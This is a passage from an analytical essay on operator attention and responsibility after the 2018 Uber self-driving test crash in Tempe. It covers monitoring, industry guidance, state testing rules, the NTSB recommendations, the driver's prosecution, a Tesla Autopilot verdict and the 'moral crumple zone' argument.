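Regular checks would have taken little time. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for its 254 operators. Watching ten minutes of video of each operator every week would have taken about 42 hours in total, or less than three hours per supervisor. On the crash trip, Vasquez looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, so a ten-minute clip would very probably have shown the problem.

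Such checks take longer to catch operators who lapse less often. Suppose a supervisor watches a clip from one randomly chosen shift each week, and every clip from a shift with a lapse shows it. For an operator who lapses on one shift in five, the chance of being caught within ten weeks is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. For an operator who lapses on one shift in 20, it is about 40 percent. Random selection matters because an operator working alone has no colleague to report a lapse.

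### Eighteen operators, but no violation rate

Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG found from its videos that 18 operators had broken the phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The retraining is hard to reconcile with the policy, which called for dismissal for phone use at the wheel. Some of the nine who stayed may have used their phones in a parked car, or managers may have been lenient.

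Dividing 18 by Tempe's 254 operators would not give a reliable violation rate, because ATG operated in several cities and the NTSB does not say that all 18 worked in Tempe. The 254 also includes only operators on staff at the time of the crash, not everyone who worked there over the previous 11 months.

The bigger problem is that ATG kept records only of checks that found an infraction, so the number of operators and hours it checked is unknown. The share of checked operators who had broken the rule would be 90 percent if managers checked 20 operators, but about 7 percent if they checked 250. Even with the right number, the rate could be too high for the whole workforce, because managers mostly checked people whom somebody had reported, and those people were probably more likely than their colleagues to have used a phone. It could also be too low, because a single clip can miss an operator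 who uses a phone on other days.

At least 18 operators broke the ban in cars that had a camera pointed at them, so ATG had good evidence before the crash that the ban and the cameras were not enough by themselves. To learn how common the problem was, ATG needed a log of every check, including the hours of video watched and the checks that found nothing.

### What Uber changed after the crash

When ATG resumed road testing in December 2018, its cars had a new camera system made by Nauto. If the operator in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video and decided whether to act. ATG said it used the system for coaching.

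The chime alone might not have prevented the Tempe crash. Vasquez's last look down began about six seconds before impact. If the chime had sounded three seconds into that look, the earlier distance calculation suggests that she would have had a little under two seconds to look up, recognise the danger and brake fully. If it had sounded after five seconds, she would already have been looking up.

The report to the supervisor could have helped more, because Vasquez's 26.5-second look came about 23 minutes before the crash. A supervisor would have had time to watch a clip and tell the operator to stop, but only if one was on duty at 9:35 on a Sunday evening.

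After the crash, ATG tightened its limits on time in the driver's seat to two hours before a break and four hours per shift. Previously, an operator could work for four and a half hours before a mandatory break, although ATG recommended one every two and a half hours. But ATG at first limited its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At the new top speed of 25 mph, a lap takes less than two and a half minutes, so an operator could complete nearly 50 laps before a break. The low speed made any failure less dangerous, but the repetition was likely to cause passive fatigue.

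Operators now had to sign the phone and disciplinary policies individually. They probably knew most of what the policies said already. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the agency's report that Vasquez knew about the phone ban. A signed policy could still have settled whether the ban covered work messages, which her lawyers later said Uber allowed operators to read on the road.

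The new training, like the old, lasted at least three weeks. It included 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before an operator could take out a test car, and it covered distraction, fatigue, emergency manoeuvres and communication between crew members. Operators had to recertify every year. Trainees on the old course had practised watching for jaywalkers on a closed track, with motorised dummies as pedestrians. Vasquez had therefore prepared for almost exactly the hazard she missed, which suggests that more practice in spotting pedestrians would not have been the main remedy.

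The broadest change was a safety management system, a method borrowed from aviation for finding and controlling risks across a whole company. It has four parts:

- Safety policy sets out who is responsible for what.
- Safety risk management identifies hazards and chooses controls for them.
- Safety assurance checks whether the controls work and looks for new hazards.
- Safety promotion covers training and communication.

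Random video checks are part of safety assurance. At the time of the crash, ATG had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no background in safety. ATG later created a separate safety department and moved operator training into it, so that the people responsible for safe testing no longer reported to those responsible for getting the testing done. Any employee could also ask for testing to be suspended.

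### Do these measures reduce lapses?

The NTSB's approval of the new measures is a reasonable judgement about how they should work, not a measurement of their effect. ATG changed so much at once that the separate effects of the cameras, shorter shifts, training and second operator cannot be determined from its later record.

Shorter stints have the most support from other research, since vigilance falls with time on watch and the Linköping shuttle operators seemed to recover during breaks. The evidence for chimes is mixed. Drivers of Autopilot-style cars respond to reminders, but many learn to silence them and go back to what they were doing. An operator who discovers that the chime sounds after four seconds could keep looking away for three. Supervisors would receive no reports about that operator, so a company that installs an alert still needs to review randomly selected video.

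A company could test the alerts fairly cheaply. It could record operators' glances away from the road for a month with the chimes off, then turn the chimes on in half the cars, chosen at random, and compare how many glances longer than two seconds each group makes per hour of automated driving. Long glances are far more common than crashes, so a company with 40 cars might get a useful answer within weeks. Supervisors would still have to step in when they saw dangerous behaviour in either group.

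### Voluntary industry guidance

Before the Tempe crash, companies could already follow J3018, SAE's guidelines for testing prototypes on public roads, first published in March 2015. The NTSB describes the first edition as giving an intermediate level of detail on operator training and oversight, but no performance criteria or test procedures. That edition also advised companies to move to more complex roads in stages. SAE published later editions in 2019 and 2020.

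AVSC published its best practice on November 8, 2019, eleven days before the NTSB adopted its report on Tempe. It is meant to complement J3018 and is much more specific. AVSC recommends that companies choose operators who have held a licence for at least three years and have no serious moving violations in the past three. It advises interviewers to look for people who like new technology but are not "naively confident" about it. It also says that any felony in at least the past three years should disqualify an applicant.

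Training then proceeds in stages, and operators must pass each one before starting the next. It begins with ordinary driving, in the classroom and on a closed course, and moves on to the sensors and the known limits of the software. Operators next do track exercises in which the system fails, followed by supervised work on public roads. They also practise noticing when their attention has drifted. This may help with brief lapses, but probably not with an operator who has decided to watch a show. AVSC says companies should never inject faults on public roads, which is sensible but means they cannot use injected faults to measure how alert operators are on a normal shift.

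The guidance is weaker on working hours. AVSC acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety operators, and tells companies to base their own limits on federal rules for other jobs. Its examples include eight or nine hours of flight time for airline pilots, 11 hours of driving for truck drivers when carrying cargo, and 12 hours for train crews. ATG's old ten-hour limit was within this range, and its new four-hour limit was far stricter. Truck drivers' limits are a doubtful guide for safety operators because steering keeps a driver busier than watching does.

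AVSC recommends real-time warnings based on signs such as the operator's alertness, gaze and hand position. If a company's system gives no warnings, AVSC recommends that the company review its trip data "periodically". A company that watched one clip of each operator a year could say that it followed this advice, though it would be very unlikely to catch anyone who lapses only occasionally. A minimum number of randomly chosen hours to review per operator would be easy to add and easy for an outsider to audit.

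*Trucking Fleet Concept of Operations for Automated Driving System-equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* also offers guidance to truck developers. It came out of a Virginia Tech project that the US Department of Transportation funded from 2020 to 2024. As with the AVSC and SAE documents, companies don't have to follow it unless a regulator or contract requires them to. AVSC suggests that states could give such documents more force by asking companies for a summary of their operator training and comparing it with the best practice.

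### Testing rules in California and elsewhere

California's rules are binding and became much more detailed in April 2026. To test with an operator on board, a company needs a two-year permit. It must certify to the California DMV that each operator is competent and join a state programme that notifies employers of changes to their drivers' records. Before using the intended roads, it must test the car under controlled conditions that resemble them.

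As of March 2024, the California Code of Regulations' *Autonomous Vehicle Test Driver Training Program* required companies to train their operators in the technology under test and to give the state a course outline. The 2026 rules still refer to this programme, and a company that changes it must file a revised application. The state can use the outline to check what the training covers, but not whether operators keep watching the road afterwards.

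The most important addition is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the automated system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It must describe the company's safety management system, including the same four parts ATG adopted. The company must also give examples of safety incidents it detected and explain how it dealt with them. A company that never looks at its cabin video would have few attention lapses to report, so a lack of examples could suggest to a careful reviewer that the company isn't checking for them. The California DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case.

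Even so, none of the 14 elements that the safety case must cover specifically mentions the operator's attention. A company could describe its operator monitoring under safety management, or it could write mainly about software. If the state finds a problem, it can now limit a company's fleet size, speed, location or operation in bad weather, according to the California DMV, although some of the new rules take effect in stages. A lower speed limit would be a suitable response to weak operator monitoring, because it gives an inattentive operator more time to react and makes a crash less severe.

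Arizona required much less. At the end of 2019, a company that tested there without anyone in the car had to send the state a written statement that it met certain basic requirements. A company with an operator on board only had to follow the rules for ordinary vehicles. The state in effect treated the operator's presence as a sufficient safeguard, 20 months after a crash in which the operator had been looking down.

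Pennsylvania, where ATG resumed its tests, responded differently to the Tempe crash. Officials told the NTSB that the crash significantly influenced the testing guidance they published in July 2018. Applicants had to explain how they would deal with fatigue and inattention. To test on roads with speed limits above 25 mph, they needed either a second operator or extra training for a lone one. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state did so, and officials asked each for more information before approving its application. Voluntary review can evidently work when companies want the state's approval, but a careless company would have the most reason not to apply.

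Britain has also relied on guidance. Its code of practice for trials calls for a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready and able to take control. The code is not law, but failing to follow it may count against a company in court. China's national rules for road tests, issued on a trial basis in 2021, are closer to California's. They require at least three years' driving experience, no record of drink-driving, and training by the company that runs the test. These requirements help to screen out unsuitable operators, but they do little to show what qualified operators do during tests.

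### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations after Tempe, but it has no power to enforce them. It asked ATG, Uber's self-driving division, to finish its safety management system. ATG expected to do so by 2024, but Uber completed its sale of the division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, in January 2021.

Two NTSB recommendations asked NHTSA to require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing, and to evaluate whether each plan included adequate monitoring of operators. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. NHTSA's guidance encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the driver's engagement was "reasonable and appropriate". In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a national review programme called AV STEP, but it fell short of the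 NTSB's request because joining would also have been voluntary.

The other three recommendations concerned the states. The NTSB asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing operator inattention, and to have experts evaluate it before issuing a permit. It also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, to encourage other states to do the same. California's 2026 rules come close to this model, since they require an application and a safety case and allow for expert review. But California already required permits before the crash, so its rules are weak evidence that the recommendations changed anything. The recommendations would have made the most difference in states with no review, and in June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing.

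### Objections to closer monitoring

A camera that films an operator for a whole shift also records private conversations, yawns and moments of distress. A company can reduce the intrusion by limiting who sees the video and by keeping only short clips around alerts, plus a random sample. But deleting the rest could remove evidence that investigators need after a crash. The NTSB could time all of Vasquez's glances because the whole trip was on video. A reasonable compromise is to store complete recordings for a fixed period but let supervisors open only the alert clips and the random sample unless there is a crash or a complaint.

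Supervisors may also receive more alerts than they can usefully review. Suppose 40 cars each run for eight hours a day and generate one report an hour. If 16 supervisors share the 320 reports, each reviews 20 a day, which takes about 40 minutes at two minutes per report. That workload is manageable, but if only one report in 20 shows a serious lapse, each supervisor sees about one a day among 19 harmless mirror checks and glances at the controls. Supervisors, like operators, must then stay alert for rare events, and they may start approving clips without really watching them. A company could check for this by adding old clips of known lapses to the queue, which endangers nobody, unlike planting faults in a moving car.

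The most serious objection to close monitoring is that it puts pressure on the people with the least power in the company. ATG encouraged operators to report their own violations, but its penalty for phone use was dismissal, so operators who reported their own phone use risked losing their jobs. Some of the Chinese safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed faced a similar threat. Fear of dismissal may discourage phone use, but it also gives operators a reason to hide tiredness and near misses.

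Companies could reduce the fear and keep some of the deterrent by coaching operators who take ordinary long glances or admit fatigue, and reserving dismissal for deliberate or repeated phone use. In February 2018, ATG sent supervisors a memo saying that tired operators could go home without being disciplined. This was a good policy, but the NTSB found that ATG had communicated nothing else about fatigue. Operators who lose wages by going home also have a reason to stay. Short breaks should not create this problem in the United States, where AVSC notes that federal rules count rest periods of up to about 20 minutes as working time.

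Monitoring can also help operators if the company uses it to examine its own decisions. If many operators look down for three seconds whenever they log an event, the tablet needs a new design, because retraining each operator would not address the cause.

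## Who is responsible for a lapse

Whether a safety operator is responsible for a lapse depends on the kind of responsibility. An operator is causally responsible for a crash if watching the road would have prevented it, and morally responsible if they deserve blame for not watching. Criminal responsibility requires a court to find that the operator committed a defined offence, such as negligent homicide. Civil liability is the duty to compensate the victims. An operator who has a first, unforeseeable seizure at the wheel may cause a crash but deserve no blame, and an employer that committed no crime may still have to pay damages.

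The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. This finding is about causation, not blame, and federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages.

A crash can have several necessary causes, so identifying them does not settle who deserves blame. Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road, and probably also if Volvo's automatic braking had been on. The median may also have contributed, because it had an X-shaped brick pattern that looked like a pathway, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving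 crash* (2019).

### The prosecution after Tempe

Tempe is in Maricopa County, but prosecutors in Yavapai County considered Uber's criminal liability because of a potential conflict of interest (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). On March 4, 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Sullivan Polk wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain its reasons.

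Polk gave no reasons for not charging Uber, so the decision is weak evidence about Uber's moral responsibility. Prosecutors may decline to charge a company because they think it behaved acceptably, or because no offence fits what it did. Polk also made the decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019).

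Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in late August 2020, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Safety Driver Charged With Negligent Homicide in Arizona Test Incident* (2020). The charge was a felony with a minimum prison sentence of one year. Her lawyers replied that Uber should have foreseen the crash. According to Phoenix New Times, they argued that the company, with help from Arizona's governor and the Tempe police, had intentionally risked the safety of the public and its own operators to stay competitive. Their motion relied heavily on the NTSB's findings.

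Vasquez's case did not go before a jury. According to Newsday (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. ABC15 reports that the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

Arizona law defines endangerment as recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Negligent homicide requires only criminal negligence, a less culpable state of mind, but the prosecution must also prove that the negligence caused a death. By pleading guilty to endangerment, Vasquez admitted to creating a serious risk but not to the crime of causing Herzberg's death. The plea also left open how far Uber's conduct should have counted in her favour.

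### When an Autopilot driver looks away

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for a crash between an inattentive driver and the company that built the car. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

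The verdict was the first by a federal jury in a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible, leaving most of the responsibility with McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. They valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. They also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total against Tesla to $243 million.

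Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it.

The two sides also disagree about a pre-trial agreement that limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla calculates the limit from its $43 million share of compensatory damages, which would cap punitive damages at $129 million and the total at $172 million. The plaintiffs calculate it from the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would allow up to $387 million in punitive damages and leave the award intact.

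Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues that carmakers should have no legal duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, it could be harder for victims to sue over weak driver monitoring when most other carmakers' monitoring is no better.

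The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, raises another objection in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026). It argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a jury uses percentages of fault to divide the cost of the harm, while punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved. A company with a one-third share of the fault could still have shown reckless disregard for life, although whether Tesla did is in dispute.

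Criminal cases have focused on the driver. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena, California, in 2019 and killed two people in another car, the Tesla's driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation.

The civil case against a company that runs a test fleet should usually be stronger than the case against Tesla, because the company both employs the person at the wheel and develops the software. Under the general American rule of vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm that an employee negligently causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A company might argue that an operator who watches a show is acting outside the scope of the job, but that would be harder to argue when the operator is in the company's test car on an assigned route.

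### The case for blaming the operator less

If people are predictably poor at monitoring a reliable machine, and the employer knew or should have known this and designed the job, an operator who misses a hazard seems to deserve little blame for a lapse that most people would eventually have in the same job.

There is good evidence that nobody can stay perfectly alert for two hours, but it applies to some lapses much more than others. In the foggy-road simulator experiment, people missed some hazards from the start, even without a phone. It would be unfair to blame an operator for such a miss, because trying harder may not have prevented it. The research is a much weaker excuse for an operator who looks at a phone, because almost anyone can leave a phone in a bag.

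Uber should have known about the risk. Research on vigilance was 70 years old by the time of the crash, and the company had already caught operators breaking its phone rule. Vasquez and other operators told NTSB investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the automated system was driving, but the software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB found that Uber did not adequately recognise the danger of complacency, so managers may not have fully understood the risk.

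An employer's knowledge does not by itself excuse the employee. Blaming the employer more does not require blaming the employee less, as it would if a jury were dividing fault by percentage. If a haulage company knows that its drivers speed and does nothing, the company deserves blame, but a driver who speeds is no less at fault. Uber's negligence reduces Vasquez's blame only if it made the lapse harder to avoid, as sending her out alone on a familiar loop at night probably did, or gave her reason to think that looking away was acceptable, as rarely checking the cabin video may have done.

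Uber designed the job, including the solo shifts, the logging tablet and the decision to switch off Volvo's automatic braking. But it also told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, partly to keep them vigilant. An operator who did so would have had trouble using a phone. The job's design is therefore a strong reason to fault Uber for relying so heavily on one person, but a weaker excuse for an operator who ignored the parts of it meant to keep her watching.

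### Choosing to look away

The strongest argument against excusing Vasquez is that a person chooses to start a show and keep looking at it, whereas a mind can wander without the person noticing. If Vasquez was watching the show, she also had ample warning that she should not. Wired reports that on her way out of Uber's garage that night, she drove past a poster of a driver staring at a phone, with the warning "It Can Wait". Arizona law also prohibited drivers from watching television or other video displays, with some exceptions.

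This reply depends on what she was doing on her phone, which is disputed. If she was reading work messages that Uber allowed, as her lawyers said, Uber had encouraged her to think she could look down safely, and much of the blame would shift to the company.

Responsibility also depends on how many other operators would have done the same. If many used their phones during the same dull shifts, Uber had created a job in which such lapses were normal, but if almost none did, the job did not make phone use hard to resist. Uber's records of its video checks are too incomplete to show how many did.

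Luck also affects the outcome. Vasquez may have behaved no worse than some of the operators Uber had caught using phones, but a pedestrian was crossing the road when she looked down. Criminal law commonly punishes people more severely when a risk they took kills someone. Those who think luck should not affect blame may find endangerment a fairer charge than homicide, because it concerns the risk she created. They also have reason to ask why a company that created much of the same risk faced no charge.

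### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the machine and, indirectly, the people who designed and managed it.

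Elish, an anthropologist, developed the idea from older accidents. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so the operators had to infer it from a misleading reading. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and its autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who were used to heavily automated planes, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. News coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes.

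Certification can add to the problem. An aircraft autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even when the handover goes wrong, so the only recognised failure is the pilot's. Similarly, the delay before emergency braking in Uber's test car left the operator to intervene, so in that respect the car performed as designed and Vasquez failed to do her part.

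Elish argues that something similar happened in the news coverage of Tempe. After the video of Vasquez looking down appeared, attention moved quickly to her. The police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator.

The crumple zone idea does not fit Vasquez perfectly. She had little control over the software, but she had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and probably enough time to use them. The Air France pilots were struggling to understand an emergency, whereas she was not looking at the road. The idea is a much better fit for an operator who really does watch the road for an hour and then misses a pedestrian. Elish does not claim that people in crumple zones are blameless, and acknowledges that the Three Mile Island operators' actions made the accident worse.

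Uber was also blamed. Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash, and the NTSB criticised it in detail. The Miami verdict shows that jurors can blame a manufacturer even when a driver was plainly distracted. The crumple zone is most visible in the criminal courts, where only Vasquez was convicted. But Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than theories of legal liability, and suggests that crumple zones are most likely to form soon after a well-publicised accident, before the causes are clear. In Tempe, prosecutors charged Vasquez nine months after the NTSB had published its findings about Uber, so ignorance of the company's failings cannot explain the charge. Prosecutors may find it easier to prove one person's recklessness than a fault spread across many managers' decisions.

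Some philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which an autonomous machine causes harm and nobody is responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI creates no such gap. This is compatible with Elish's argument, because someone may always deserve the blame even if the public and the courts often blame the wrong person, or only one of several responsible people.

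### What shared responsibility requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes finding who was at fault for a past event from deciding what each person ought to do in the future. Sharing responsibility for test driving means assigning each duty, before a crash, to someone who can carry it out.

Operators can reasonably promise to arrive rested, put their phones out of reach, take over when in doubt and say when they can no longer concentrate, but they cannot promise to notice every hazard. A contract or policy that requires constant, perfect attention makes every miss a breach, which is convenient for the employer but does not prevent lapses.

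The employer has to plan for the hazards that operators still miss by keeping an independent safeguard, such as automatic braking, and telling operators accurately which safeguards are on. It also has to let tired operators stop without losing pay. A carmaker that sells partial automation has no supervisor to send a tired customer home, so it has to rely more on driver monitoring and on limiting where the system works.

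Before allowing a test, regulators should ask what will protect other road users when the operator misses something. If a company's only answer is that its operators must pay attention, a regulator that accepts it shares responsibility for any harm a lapse causes. Prosecutors should examine the company's decisions as closely as the operator's conduct. When they clear a company, they should publish their reasons so that others can judge whether the evidence or the law prevented charges.

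After a crash, investigators can ask whether another careful, trained operator would probably have made the same mistake in the same job, a question known in aviation as the substitution test. If so, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed and supervised the job. Random checks of other operators' cabin video would help investigators answer the question.
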